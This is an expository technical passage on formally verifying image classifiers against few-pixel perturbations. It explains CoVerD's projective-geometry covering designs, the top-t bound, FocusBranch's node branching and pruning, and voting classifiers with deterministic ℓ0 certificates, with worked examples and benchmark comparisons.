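Larger spaces use arithmetic with a finite set of q numbers. If q is prime, these are 0 to q − 1, and every result is replaced by its remainder after division by q. A point is a list of m + 1 such numbers, not all zero, and two lists represent the same point if one is a multiple of the other. There are q^(m+1) − 1 lists, and each point accounts for q − 1 of them, so the number of points is

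v′ = (q^(m+1) − 1)/(q − 1)

A block contains all the points that result from adding multiples of t independent points. By the same count, its size is

k′ = (q^t − 1)/(q − 1)

Any t points lie in at least one block because they span a subspace no larger than a block. The construction works for every prime power q and every m ≥ t ≥ 2. The Fano plane is the case q = m = t = 2.

These formulas allow few sizes. No q and m give exactly 784 or 1,024 points, so Calzone could not use such a covering for a standard image. The blocks can also be too large. An image of 364 pixels with t = 5 would match q = 3 and m = 5, but each block would have 121 pixels, a third of the image. A verifier is unlikely to prove that so many pixels can change freely without altering the prediction.

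### Cutting a covering down to the image

CoVerD starts with a space that has more points than the image has pixels. It picks v of the points at random, assigns one to each pixel, and deletes all other points from the blocks. The result, called a covering verification design, still covers every set of t pixels, because the corresponding points shared a block in the original covering and deleting other points doesn't separate them.

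The table shows what remains of the Fano plane for two different choices of four points.

| Original line | Keeping 4, 5, 6, 7 | Keeping 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | empty | {1, 2, 3} |
| {1, 4, 6} | {4, 6} | {1, 4} |
| {1, 5, 7} | {5, 7} | {1} |
| {2, 4, 7} | {4, 7} | {2, 4} |
| {2, 5, 6} | {5, 6} | {2} |
| {3, 4, 5} | {4, 5} | {3, 4} |
| {3, 6, 7} | {6, 7} | {3} |

Both choices cover all six pairs of the four remaining points. A block with fewer than t pixels doesn't cover any set of t pixels, so the verifier can skip it. This leaves six checks for the first choice and four for the second.

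Gordon, Kuperberg and Patashnik (1995), in *New Constructions for Covering Designs*, also delete points in this way, but then make all blocks the same size by adding points to those that are too small and splitting those that are too large. CoVerD omits both steps because a small block is easier to prove robust without extra pixels, and a large one may be proved robust without being split. If a large block fails, CoVerD refines it like any other failed block.

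### The mean and variance of the block size

The two choices of points give different block sizes, but the mean is 12/7 in both cases and the variance is 24/49. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* proves that this is true in general. Whichever v points remain, the mean μ and variance σ² of the block size are

μ = v·k′/v′

σ² = μ · ( 1 + (v − 1)(k′ − 1)/(v′ − 1) − μ )

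The variance is never larger than the mean.

The proof relies on the symmetry of the original covering. Every point lies in the same number of blocks, r, and every two points lie together in the same number of blocks, λ. In the Fano plane, r = 3 and λ = 1. The paper uses induction on the number of remaining points, but counting gives the same result:

1. Each remaining point appears in r blocks, so the block sizes add up to vr. Dividing by the number of blocks, b, gives the mean. Since the original blocks contain bk′ = v′r places in total, vr/b equals vk′/v′.
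2. The square of a block's size is the number of ordered pairs of points in it, including each point paired with itself. Over all blocks, the v remaining points are paired with themselves vr times, and the v(v − 1) ordered pairs of different points appear λ times each. The squares therefore add up to vr + v(v − 1)λ.
3. Neither total depends on which points remain. Dividing the second total by b and subtracting μ² gives the variance.

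For the Fano plane with four points, the sizes add up to 4 × 3 = 12 and their squares to 12 + 12 = 24, so the mean is 12/7 and the variance is 24/7 − 144/49 = 24/49. The sizes in the table match both totals. They are 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 for the first choice and 3, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 for the second.

### Why the number of blocks can fall below the Schönheim bound

For 784 pixels, the paper compares the number of blocks in each design with the Schönheim bound for blocks of the mean size, rounded up. The average ratio is 0.92 for t = 4 and 0.85 for t = 5.

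A ratio below 1 doesn't contradict the bound, because the bound assumes that no block is larger than k, and covering verification designs contain blocks larger than the mean. In the small example, the mean of 12/7 rounds up to 2, and covering all pairs of four points with blocks of two takes six blocks. The second choice needs only four non-trivial blocks, because one of them has three points and covers three pairs.

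Unequal sizes help because the number of t-pixel sets in a block grows much faster than the block's size. For t = 4, a block of 34 pixels covers 46,376 sets. Two blocks of 28 and 40 pixels also average 34 pixels, but they cover an average of 55,932 sets each, about 21% more. However, larger blocks are harder to prove robust, so a smaller covering does not always reduce the running time.

### Choosing a design without building it

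CoVerD has to choose q and m before it starts verifying. Building every candidate covering would take too much time and memory, but the formulas give the number of blocks and the mean and variance of their sizes directly. To predict the running time, CoVerD also needs an estimate of how many blocks have each size.

The paper estimates these numbers from a Gaussian distribution with the correct mean and variance. For example, it estimates the share of blocks with k pixels as the probability of a value between k − 0.5 and k + 0.5. It uses this approximation because the block sizes of its designs look Gaussian, especially when there are many blocks and their mean size is large. The theorem does not justify the approximation, because distributions with the same mean and variance can have different shapes, as the two versions of the Fano plane show.

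The random choice of points makes this plausible. For any one block, the number of points that remain follows a hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement and is often close to a Gaussian. The distribution of block sizes, averaged over all possible choices of points, therefore has the same shape. But CoVerD uses only one choice, and the theorem does not guarantee that its block sizes are close to this average. According to the paper, the resemblance may also disappear if a program selects the points by some other rule. As with Calzone, an inaccurate estimate can only make verification slower.

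The other quantities are those of Calzone's planner: the share p_k of k-pixel blocks that pass, the average time s_k per check and the expected time F(k) to deal with a failed block. If N_k is the estimated number of blocks with k pixels, the predicted total time is

T = Σ N_k · ( s_k + (1 − p_k) · F(k) )

The sum runs from k = t to 200. Calzone stops at 99, but CoVerD samples larger sets because a design can contain blocks well above its mean size. If the mean is at most 99, the standard deviation is less than 10, so blocks of more than 200 pixels are extremely unlikely. CoVerD limits the extra work by taking fewer samples per size once ten sizes have had no successes.

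The paper describes one run on a handwritten digit with t = 4 and the fully connected network 6×200 PGD. CoVerD compared 50 candidates, including these two:

| | q = 23, m = 4 | q = 19, m = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 292,561 | 137,561 |
| Mean block size | 34.1 | 41.3 |
| Share that pass near the mean size | 94.05% | 65.85% |
| Predicted time | 21.2 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

The q = 23 design has more than twice as many blocks as the q = 19 design, but its predicted time is shorter. Checking every block once takes roughly ten minutes for q = 23 and five for q = 19, at about 16 to 17 milliseconds per check on eight graphics processors. Refinements would then add about 11 minutes for q = 23 and 23 minutes for q = 19.

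CoVerD chose q = 23 and finished the verification in 23.5 minutes, 10.8% longer than predicted, after about a minute of planning. It made 659,326 checks, or about one for every 24,000 sets of four pixels, and 44% of the checks were for blocks in the first covering. The blocks it checked had between 8 and 62 pixels, so it never had to pass a set of exactly four pixels to the mixed-integer solver.

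### Building the blocks one at a time

The original coverings can be very large. One that CoVerD used for t = 5 has q = 17 and m = 5, which gives 1,508,598 points and equally many blocks of 88,741 points each. The paper estimates that storing it would take 124 GB at one byte per number. But numbers up to 1.5 million need three bytes each, so a simple list would take about three times as much. After CoVerD deletes all but 784 points, the blocks contain 46 pixels on average.

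CoVerD therefore never builds the original blocks. Each block consists of the points that satisfy m − t + 1 linear equations, so the program only has to test which of the v remaining points satisfy them. For the Fano plane, this takes one equation per block. Suppose the points have the following codes, with arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0:

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
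| Code | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 111 | 101 | 110 |

The equation "the second digit is 0" gives the line {1, 4, 6}. If only points 4, 5, 6 and 7 remain, the program tests their four codes and finds the block {4, 6} without testing point 1. The equation "the first two digits add up to 0" gives the block {5, 7} in the same way.

In the full program, CoVerD stores the codes of all v pixels as the columns of a matrix. It multiplies this matrix by the matrix of equations for a block, and the columns that become zero correspond to the pixels in that block. To avoid producing the same block twice, it writes each system of equations in a standard form, the reduced row echelon form. Each graphics processor generates a share of the blocks and checks each one before requesting the next.

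This also removes Calzone's limit of 10⁷ blocks and the need to store a first covering for every image size. CoVerD still uses a database for refinements, where the coverings are much smaller. Its implementation allows only prime values of q because matrix multiplication was too slow for other prime powers. It therefore cannot use every covering that the theory provides.

### CoVerD compared with Calzone

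*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* compares CoVerD with Calzone on the networks, images and time limits from Calzone's tests. The images come from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and both verifiers ran on a computer with eight A100 graphics processors. For robust images, CoVerD was faster on average by a factor of 1.3 at t = 3, 2.8 at t = 4 and 5.1 at t = 5.

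Calzone was sometimes faster on easy cases. At t = 3, the cases where it was faster typically took little time with either program. In the main comparison at t = 4, Calzone was faster on 13 cases, and both programs finished all of them within seven minutes. On Calzone's hardest benchmarks, CoVerD was slower on only two cases, both non-robust, and finished them within 140 seconds.

CoVerD was also tested on three networks with larger values of t than Calzone's experiments had used for them, up to t = 6. The tests used ten images per network, minus any misclassified ones, and a five-hour limit. CoVerD finished 73% of these cases and timed out on the rest. The finished cases include non-robust images, which usually take much less time. CoVerD proved some images robust at t = 6 within 42 minutes.

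The following table gives the average number of GPUPoly checks per robust image for some of the networks.

| Dataset | Network | t = 3 | t = 4 | t = 5 | t = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6×200 PGD | 47,000 | 3.5 million | – | – |
| MNIST | ConvSmall PGD | 9,900 | 172,000 | 1.7 million | 5.9 million |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 217,000 | – | – | – |
| Fashion-MNIST | ConvSmall PGD | 25,000 | 644,000 | 2.7 million | – |
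| CIFAR-10 | ConvSmall PGD | 5.8 million | – | – | – |

The averages probably understate how quickly the work grows with t, because images that reach the time limit, which are likely to be the hardest, do not count as robust. The work also depends heavily on the network. For CIFAR-10, CoVerD needed about as many checks at t = 3 as for the MNIST version of ConvSmall PGD at t = 6. A 32 × 32 image has only 2.2 times as many three-pixel sets as a 28 × 28 image, yet at t = 3 the CIFAR-10 network took about 580 times as many checks as the MNIST one. Most of the difference must therefore come from blocks that GPUPoly could not prove robust at larger sizes.

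CoVerD rarely needed the mixed-integer solver. On the MNIST version of ConvSmall PGD, it made no solver calls for robust images at t = 5 and t = 6. The main exception was CIFAR-10, where it averaged 1,934 calls per robust image at t = 3.

### Adding the top-t bound

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen replaced CoVerD's box checks with the top-t bound, so that more of the large blocks pass.

They tested the new version on eight networks, each with the largest t from the earlier CoVerD experiments. For each network, they used the first ten test images except those it misclassified, which gave 72 cases in total. Because CoVerD chooses its points at random, they ran every case with three different random seeds. Each run had a five-hour limit and used eight GPUs.

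The new version was between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast on robust images, depending on the network, with a geometric mean of 3.16. For each network, the table shows the robust case that took the new version longest among those it finished, using the first seed.

| Dataset | Network | t | CoVerD | CoVerD with top-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6×200 PGD | 4 | 247 minutes | 74 minutes |
| MNIST | ConvSmall | 5 | over 5 hours | 128 minutes |
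| MNIST | ConvSmall PGD | 6 | over 5 hours | 194 minutes |
| MNIST | ConvMed PGD | 5 | 213 minutes | 62 minutes |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 3 | 252 minutes | 216 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST | ConvSmall PGD | 5 | 70 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST | ConvMed PGD | 4 | 98 minutes | 41 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvSmall PGD | 3 | 225 minutes | 158 minutes |

The reported factors leave out seven cases in which the original CoVerD reached the time limit with all three seeds. The new version finished six of these in 1 to 3.5 hours each, so the factors understate its advantage. Only one of the 72 cases remained undecided, an image from Fashion-MNIST at t = 5. Ten images per network are too few to estimate reliably how many images each network classifies robustly, but enough to show a consistent difference in speed.

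The gain was smallest for the two networks tested at t = 3, with a factor of 1.24 for ConvBig and about 1.4 for the CIFAR-10 network, compared with roughly three to seven for the other six. This is possibly because larger blocks save more checks when t is larger. The number of blocks in a good covering is roughly proportional to 1/k^t, where k is the block size, so increasing k from 40 to 50 pixels reduces the number of blocks by a factor of about 2 at t = 3 and about 3 at t = 5. These two networks may also be harder to verify for other reasons, since the earlier experiments had not gone beyond t = 3 on them.

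The choice of bound matters more than using a smaller input set. When Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tried the ℓ1-like polytope on the fully connected network, CoVerD ran slower than with its original box checks.

The top-t version was sometimes slower than the original on cases that both finished within minutes. The clearest examples are non-robust images, where the running time depends on how soon the program reaches a counterexample. For one handwritten digit, the original took 2.2 minutes and the top-t version 20.7 with one seed, but with another seed the original took 3.0 minutes and the top-t version 2.2. For one non-robust Fashion-MNIST image, the original took 15 to 135 minutes across the three seeds, and the top-t version took 6 to 23 minutes.

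## Branching on partly chosen pixel sets

Each check in Calzone and CoVerD covers only attacks whose changed pixels all lie in one block. FocusBranch, the verifier by Deng and colleagues, can instead choose some of the changed pixels and leave the rest unspecified. For example, when t = 5, one check can cover all attacks that change two particular pixels and up to three others anywhere in the image. Such a check is harder to pass than one for a small block, because any pixel can change. But if it passes, it covers about 79 million sets of five pixels in a 28 × 28 image, whereas a block of 50 pixels covers 2.1 million.

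### What a node contains

A node (S, l) consists of a set S of pixels and a level l between 0 and t, where S has at least l pixels. It contains every image that meets two conditions:

- at most t pixels differ from the original image
- at most t − l of these changed pixels lie outside S

Deng and colleagues give the example of an image with eight pixels, a budget of t = 4 and the node ({1, 3, 7, 8}, 2). At most two changed pixels may then lie outside S. The first two rows of the table are their test cases.

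| Changed pixels | Changed pixels outside S | In the node? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 6 | 5, 6 | yes |
| 2, 4, 5, 7 | 2, 4, 5 | no |
| 1, 3, 7, 8 | none | yes |
| 5, 6 | 5, 6 | yes |

An attacker who uses the whole budget of four must change at least two pixels of S and may change more. An attacker who changes fewer than four pixels may change fewer than two in S, or none if only two pixels change in total. The node contains 53 of the 70 possible sets of four pixels, while a CoVerD check of the block {1, 3, 7, 8} covers just one.

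### Two ways to split a node

FocusBranch starts with a node that contains the whole ℓ0-ball. If linear bounds can't prove a node safe, the program splits it into smaller nodes, its children, and checks those. How it splits a node depends on whether S has more than l pixels (a super node) or exactly l (a concrete node).

To split a super node, FocusBranch keeps the level and replaces S with the blocks of a covering design. The node ({1, 3, 7, 8}, 2) has three children:

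({1, 3, 7}, 2), ({1, 3, 8}, 2), ({3, 7, 8}, 2)

The blocks only have to cover every set of l pixels in S, not every set of t. At low levels, this takes far fewer blocks. For a 28 × 28 image and blocks of at most 50 pixels, 496 blocks can cover all pairs, but covering all sets of five takes at least 1.16 million.

FocusBranch splits a concrete node by adding one pixel to S and raising the level by one. In the eight-pixel image, the node ({1, 3}, 2) has six children of the form ({1, 3, v}, 3), where v is 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8.

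In both cases, the children together contain every image in the parent (S, l). For any such image, let T be the set of its changed pixels.

- **Super node.** If T has at least l pixels in S, choose l of them. Some block contains all l, so at most t − l pixels of T lie outside that block. If T has fewer than l pixels in S, some block contains all of these, so no more of T lies outside the block than outside S.
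- **Concrete node.** If T has a pixel v outside S, the child that adds v has one fewer changed pixel outside its set. This matches its limit, which is also lower by one. If all of T lies in S, every child contains the image.

For example, the parent ({1, 3, 7, 8}, 2) contains an image whose changed pixels are 2, 4, 7 and 8. The child with the block {3, 7, 8} also contains it, because only two of the changed pixels, 2 and 4, lie outside that block.

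The search always ends. Splitting a super node shrinks S until it has only l pixels, and each later split raises the level until l = t. The node then contains only changes to t particular pixels. If the linear bounds still fail, FocusBranch passes it to the mixed-integer solver.

### One safe parent is enough

A set of three pixels contains three pairs, so a concrete node at level 3 has three possible parents. For instance, the node ({1, 3, 7}, 3) lies inside the level-2 nodes for {1, 3}, {1, 7} and {3, 7}. If any of these parents is safe, so is the node for {1, 3, 7}. FocusBranch therefore checks a concrete node at level l + 1 only if all l + 1 of its parents have failed. Deng and colleagues call this cross-parent pruning.

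To apply it, the program splits all failed concrete nodes of one level together. It writes each set in increasing order and adds only pixels with higher numbers than the last one, so {1, 3, 7} is generated only once, from {1, 3}. It then looks up the new set's other parents in the list of failed nodes and drops the set if any of them is missing.

Suppose t = 5 and 300 of the 306,936 pairs in a 28 × 28 image fail. If the failed pairs are all the pairs among 25 pixels, about 230,000 sets of three pixels contain a failed pair. All three pairs fail in only 2,300 of these sets, so FocusBranch checks just those. If no two failed pairs share a pixel, it doesn't have to check any sets of three. Every set of five pixels then contains a safe pair, so the proof is complete.

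### The bound for a node

To check a node, FocusBranch needs the exact minimum and maximum of a linear function over the images in that node. For the minimum, it first computes the largest drop that each pixel can cause on its own, as in the plain top-t bound. It then selects pixels in two steps:

1. It takes the l pixels in S with the largest drops.
2. It takes the t − l pixels with the largest drops among all the others, including those still left in S.

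The minimum is the function's value on the original image minus the drops of these t pixels. For a maximum, the program uses the largest increases instead.

In the example by Deng and colleagues, with S = {1, 3, 7, 8}, l = 2 and t = 4, this rule selects pixels 1 and 7 from S and then pixels 2 and 4. The following made-up values lead to the same selection:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
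|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In S | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Largest drop | 3 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

The total drop for the node is 3 + 2 + 9 + 8 = 22. The plain top-t bound uses pixels 2, 4, 5 and 6 and gives a total drop of 28, but all four pixels lie outside S, where the node allows only two changes.

If the function is the input of a ReLU and equals 25 on the original image, its minimum is 3 over the node and −3 over the whole ball. The ReLU could therefore be active or inactive over the whole ball, but it is always active within the node, so the verifier doesn't need to approximate it there.

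The rule is exact because the strongest attack in the node can always include the pixels the rule selects. No drop is negative, so the attacker loses nothing by using all t changes, at least l of which must be in S. If an attack leaves out one of the l strongest pixels in S, it must use another pixel of S that is no stronger, and swapping the two can't weaken the attack. An attack that includes these l pixels satisfies the node's condition whatever its other pixels are, so the best choice for the other t − l is the pixels with the largest remaining drops.

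The node bound helps most when the chosen pixels have little effect. Suppose t = 5 and S consists of two pixels in the empty background of a digit. If neither has much influence on the network, the check is about as hard as checking the whole image with t = 3. If all pixels had the same influence on a function, the node bound on that function would be no tighter than the top-t bound.

### Levels between zero and t

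At level 0, the node (∅, 0) contains the whole ℓ0-ball, and FocusBranch computes the plain top-t bound over all pixels. auto_LiRPA's ℓ0 code uses the same method, except that FocusBranch counts whole pixels. At level t, every changed pixel must lie in S, so the check is the same as the one Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen added to CoVerD.

The levels in between are new. The table shows the options for a 28 × 28 image and t = 5 if FocusBranch uses only concrete nodes.

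| Level | Number of concrete nodes | Sets of five pixels in each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.4 × 10¹² |
| 1 | 784 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 2 | 306,936 | 79 million |
| 3 | 80 million | 304,590 |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 780 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10¹² | 1 |

If all pairs pass at level 2, the proof takes 306,936 checks, or about five minutes at a millisecond each. Super nodes can reduce this number by checking many pairs together.

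Low levels work poorly for convolutional networks. Below level t, at least one changed pixel can be anywhere in the image, so every neuron's range has to allow for a change. As with the plain top-t bound, this loosens the ranges more in convolutional networks than in fully connected ones.

The ten-pixel network from the earlier sections is an extreme case, because each of its ReLUs depends on a single pixel. With t = 2, the top-t bound on its margin is −0.2. At level 1, choosing one of the two changed pixels leaves the bound at −0.2, because the other can still affect any ReLU. At level 2, the pixels outside S can no longer change, and the bound for a set of k pixels becomes 0.8 − 0.1k, which is positive for k up to seven.

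### A related method for sparse signals

Fixing some positions and leaving the rest open is an older idea than FocusBranch. *Verified Neural Compressed Sensing* (Bunel, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2024) used it to verify networks that reconstruct sparse signals, which are lists of numbers that are mostly zero. The network receives fewer measurements than the signal has entries, and has to determine which entries are not zero. In most experiments, the signals had exactly five non-zero entries, each between a fixed positive minimum and 1. The verifier had to prove that the network identifies the right positions for every such signal.

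Their verifier also bounds many position sets at once by selecting the entries with the lowest contributions to a linear function. When the bound fails, it has to divide the sets. One simple split separates the signals where a chosen entry is zero from those where it is not. For a signal with 50 entries, this puts 1,906,884 position sets on one side and 211,876 on the other. Bunel and colleagues rejected this split as too unbalanced. The ratio is nine to one, but the numbers printed in their paper imply about 900 to one.

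Each child adds the next non-zero entry in numerical order and sets the skipped entries to zero. If entry 3 is the last one chosen so far, the child that adds entry 7 sets entries 4, 5 and 6 to zero. Once all five positions are known, the verifier repeatedly halves the widest range of values, without calling a mixed-integer solver, until the bounds prove robustness or it finds a counterexample.

The method proved every network in these experiments correct, for signals with up to 50 entries, taking between seconds and hours. A 28 × 28 image has more than a million times as many five-pixel sets as a 50-entry signal has five-position sets.

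FocusBranch could also rule out changes to skipped pixels. According to Deng and colleagues, this would make the bounds slightly tighter and stop the children from overlapping. But each node would need its own list of pixels that may still change, so it would take more memory to store and more computation to check. It would also prevent cross-parent pruning, because verifying a node for {3, 7} with changes to pixel 1 ruled out doesn't prove that {1, 3, 7} is safe. Deng and colleagues chose to keep the pruning, but did not measure how the two options compare.

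### How FocusBranch chooses the starting level

Starting at a low level gives fewer nodes, but more of them fail. FocusBranch chooses the starting level separately for each image by sampling nodes at every level. By default, it checks up to 800 super nodes for each level and size of S, and up to 20,000 concrete nodes per level for fully connected networks or 2,000 for most convolutional ones. It uses the samples to measure how often each kind of node passes and how long a check takes.

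For each possible starting level, the program then adds up two costs:

- **Reaching the concrete nodes.** For the starting level itself, FocusBranch uses the dynamic programming from Calzone to choose the sizes of the super nodes and estimate the running time. From level 3 upwards, it can start with one of CoVerD's coverings from projective geometry, but this only has to cover sets of l pixels instead of t.
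- **Checking higher levels.** FocusBranch estimates how many concrete nodes will have only failed parents at each later level. It multiplies the number of l-pixel sets by the square of the failure rate one level below.

It starts at the level with the lowest total. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the formula for higher levels is inaccurate but say it works in practice. If 300 pairs fail, for example, the formula predicts about 80 sets of three whose pairs all failed, but the true number can be anywhere from 0 to 2,300, depending on how the pairs overlap.

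Random samples can also miss rare failures. Before sampling, FocusBranch therefore follows some of the nodes with the worst bounds from level to level, up to 50 per level for fully connected networks and 5 for convolutional ones. If it finds failures at level 3 or above, it limits the average size of the first blocks at that level to 15 pixels. Without this limit, the samples might lead it to choose very large blocks, and the few dangerous sets would then cause a long series of refinements.

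At t = 5, FocusBranch started below level 5 in 290 of the 367 cases it verified on fully connected networks, but in only one of 274 on convolutional networks.

### Comparison at five changed pixels

Deng and colleagues compared FocusBranch with both versions of CoVerD on eleven networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They used the first 100 images per dataset and left out misclassified images and those with a known counterexample for t = 5. This gave 740 cases, each with a 30-minute time limit on a machine with four H100 GPUs.

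| Network type | Cases | FocusBranch | CoVerD with top-t | CoVerD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 421 | 367 | 179 | 1 |
| Convolutional | 319 | 274 | 196 | 99 |
| Total | 740 | 641 | 375 | 100 |

FocusBranch verified 87% of the cases, compared with 51% for CoVerD with the top-t bound and 14% for the original CoVerD. The time limit was much shorter than the five hours in the earlier CoVerD experiments, so CoVerD might be able to verify more of the cases if given more time.

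Five of the six fully connected networks were also trained specifically against ℓ0 attacks, which generally makes verification easier. FocusBranch still did better on the sixth, verifying 47 of 68 cases compared with 9 for CoVerD with top-t.

### The gain from branching and the gain from batching

The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the new nodes, because FocusBranch also checks nodes in batches of hundreds or thousands on a graphics processor. CoVerD can divide its work among several processors but doesn't support batching.

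In one experiment, Deng and colleagues switched off parts of the branching and left batching on. They tested 70 cases on a single fully connected network at t = 5.

| Version | Verified cases |
|---|---|
| Full FocusBranch | 61 |
| Concrete nodes only, starting at level 0 | 49 |
| Level t only | 56 |

Both restrictions reduced the number of verified cases, but starting only at level t reduced it by just five. That version divides the ℓ0-ball the same way as CoVerD with top-t, which verified 31 of the same 70 cases. So most of FocusBranch's advantage on this network probably comes from batching and other implementation differences. Deng and colleagues chose the network because FocusBranch started at level t in many cases but below it in others, so the result may not be typical.

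They also repeated the main comparison without parallel processing, using one GPU and checking one node at a time. The following table combines the results for t = 5 and t = 6, plus one large convolutional network at t = 3. It omits CIFAR-10, on which neither program verified anything without parallel processing.

| Network type | Parallel processing | Cases | FocusBranch | CoVerD with top-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
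| Fully connected | on | 781 | 567 | 249 |
| Fully connected | off | 781 | 292 | 197 |
| Convolutional | on | 614 | 449 | 264 |
| Convolutional | off | 614 | 140 | 155 |

On convolutional networks, FocusBranch's speed advantage on the cases that both programs verified fell from a factor of 11.5 to 1.1. One would expect this if almost every proof starts at level t, where the two methods make the same kind of check. The gain on these networks therefore comes mainly from batching.

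On fully connected networks, FocusBranch still verified 95 more cases and was 5.5 times as fast on the cases that both programs verified. Its advantage was clearest on four of the networks trained against ℓ0 attacks, where it verified 268 cases without parallel processing, compared with 201 for CoVerD with top-t, which used parallel processing.

Branching may help more than the test shows, because FocusBranch also drew far fewer samples in this setting and so had less information for choosing its starting level.

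### Slow searches, repeated work and timing noise

FocusBranch can be slow to find an attack. To fill its batches, it processes many nodes at one level before moving to the next, so it may take a long time to reach the sets of exactly t pixels, where the mixed-integer solver could find a counterexample. Deng and colleagues recommend running a separate attack program first, as they did in their tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

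The program also repeats some work because the blocks of a covering design overlap. Even concrete nodes can cover the same attacks several times. At level 2, FocusBranch covers all 306,936 pairs of pixels in a 28 × 28 image, but for t = 5 a quarter of them would be enough. If the pixels are divided into four groups of 196, any five changed pixels include two from the same group, so the 76,440 pairs within the groups cover the whole ℓ0-ball. However, leaving out the other pairs would leave fewer safe parents for pruning at level 3.

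Small variations in measured running times can change the outcome near the time limit. If all sampled nodes of several sizes pass, the planner assumes that none of these sizes will need refinement and chooses between them by speed alone. The measured speeds are often nearly equal, so random timing differences can determine which size it chooses. On the network from the 70-case experiment, without parallel processing, FocusBranch verified 15 cases in one run and 18 in another, while CoVerD with top-t verified 18 and then 12, reversing their order.

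Deng and colleagues later replaced the raw measurements in FocusBranch with smooth curves. If all samples of one size pass but some samples of another size at the same level fail, the curve still gives the first size a failure rate above zero. In their tests, the new version chose the same plan every time. The published results come from the earlier version.

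## Deterministic certificates for classifiers that vote

The verifiers described so far start from a trained network. Someone who is free to choose the classifier can instead build one whose structure limits the effect of each changed pixel. Proving robustness then only requires counting, with no bounds on neurons and no search over pixel sets.

*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) presents a classifier of this kind called feature partition aggregation. It divides the pixels into separate groups and trains a small model, called a submodel, on each group. Each submodel votes for a class, and the class with the most votes is the prediction. Since each pixel belongs to only one group, changing it can alter at most one vote.

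### Counting votes

Suppose that 18 of 25 submodels vote for "3" and the other 7 vote for "8". If five votes move from "3" to "8", "3" still wins by 13 to 12, but a sixth gives "8" the majority. The attacker must change at least one pixel for each vote moved, so changing any five pixels cannot change the prediction.

In general, if the winner has V₁ votes and the runner-up has V₂, the certified number of pixels is

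⌊(V₁ − V₂ − e)/2⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and e is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. In this scheme, the class with the lower number wins ties. The certificate can never exceed half the number of submodels, so 25 submodels can certify at most 12 pixels.

The argument works for any type of submodel, including decision trees, and a colour pixel counts once. It also covers changes to the training data. An attacker who changes the same five pixel positions in every training image and in the test image still affects at most five submodels. However, the training labels must be correct, because all submodels learn from them and one false label could affect every vote.

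Votes are whole numbers, so rounding errors can't distort the count. But the certificate assumes that a submodel whose pixels stay the same will repeat its vote. That assumption could fail if the hardware or the order of calculations changes between certification and use.

### Dividing the pixels and using second choices

The certificate is valid for any division of the pixels, but a good division makes more submodels vote correctly. For images, Hammoudeh and Lowd number the pixels row by row and assign them to the submodels in turn, which spreads each group across the image. With 25 submodels on CIFAR-10, this correctly classified and certified 67.6% of the test images against four-pixel perturbations, versus 60.8% for a random division. Some numbers of submodels work badly with this method. With 32 submodels and an image 32 pixels wide, for example, each submodel would receive a single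 column.

Groups may also overlap, but then each changed pixel can affect several votes, and finding the exact certificate is NP-hard in general. In the CIFAR-10 test just described, overlapping groups raised the result for random division to at most 64.3%, still below the result for the regular pattern.

Simple voting does not count the second choices of submodels that vote for neither of the two leading classes. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore also use a run-off, which Rezaei and colleagues had developed to defend against altered training data. The two classes with the most votes go to a second round, in which every submodel votes for whichever of the two it scores higher.

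Suppose the votes for classes A, B and C are 11, 8 and 6. Under simple voting, A's lead of three certifies only one pixel. Now suppose that all submodels that voted for C prefer A to B, and all that voted for B prefer A to C. A wins the run-off against B by 17 to 8, so B would need five changed votes to overtake it. The attacker can instead keep A out of the second round with four changed votes, which can make the first-round result 7, 10 and 8. Three changed votes cannot put both rivals ahead of A, so the run-off certifies three pixels.

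### Randomized ablation

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, had earlier used a vote with a single network. For each vote, their method keeps k randomly chosen pixels and replaces the others with a "no information" symbol that differs from every colour. The prediction is the class the network returns most often over all possible choices of k pixels.

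If an attacker changes t of v pixels, a vote can change only if at least one of them is among the k that remain. The probability of this is

Δ = 1 − (v − t choose k)/(v choose k)

Suppose the network returns class c for a share p of all choices. After the attack, this share is at least p − Δ, so c still wins if p − Δ is above one half.

For a 28 × 28 image with k = 45 and t = 8, Δ is about 0.378, so p has to exceed 0.878. Nobody can calculate p exactly, because there are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose the pixels. Levine and Feizi estimate it from 10,000 random choices. If 9,000 of these give the same class, p is at least about 0.895 with 95% confidence, which is enough to certify the prediction against changes to eight pixels. But p may be lower if the sample was unusually favourable, so the certificate holds only with high probability.

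It also describes an ideal vote over all choices. In practice, the program that classifies images estimates the result of this vote from a separate sample and abstains if the leading classes are too close.

### Making the guarantee certain

Fixing the random choices in advance makes the predictions repeatable, but does not by itself make the guarantee certain. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proposes drawing the random choices once and reusing them in a majority vote for every input. Its theorem shows that the resulting classifier performs about as well under attack as the original, but only with high probability over the initial draw.

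A deterministic guarantee needs a limit on how many of the fixed votes each pixel can affect. If no pixel appears in more than m of the chosen sets, changing t pixels can alter at most t·m votes. If the sets are disjoint, m = 1. The pixels can be divided into disjoint sets at random, because the limit holds for every such division.

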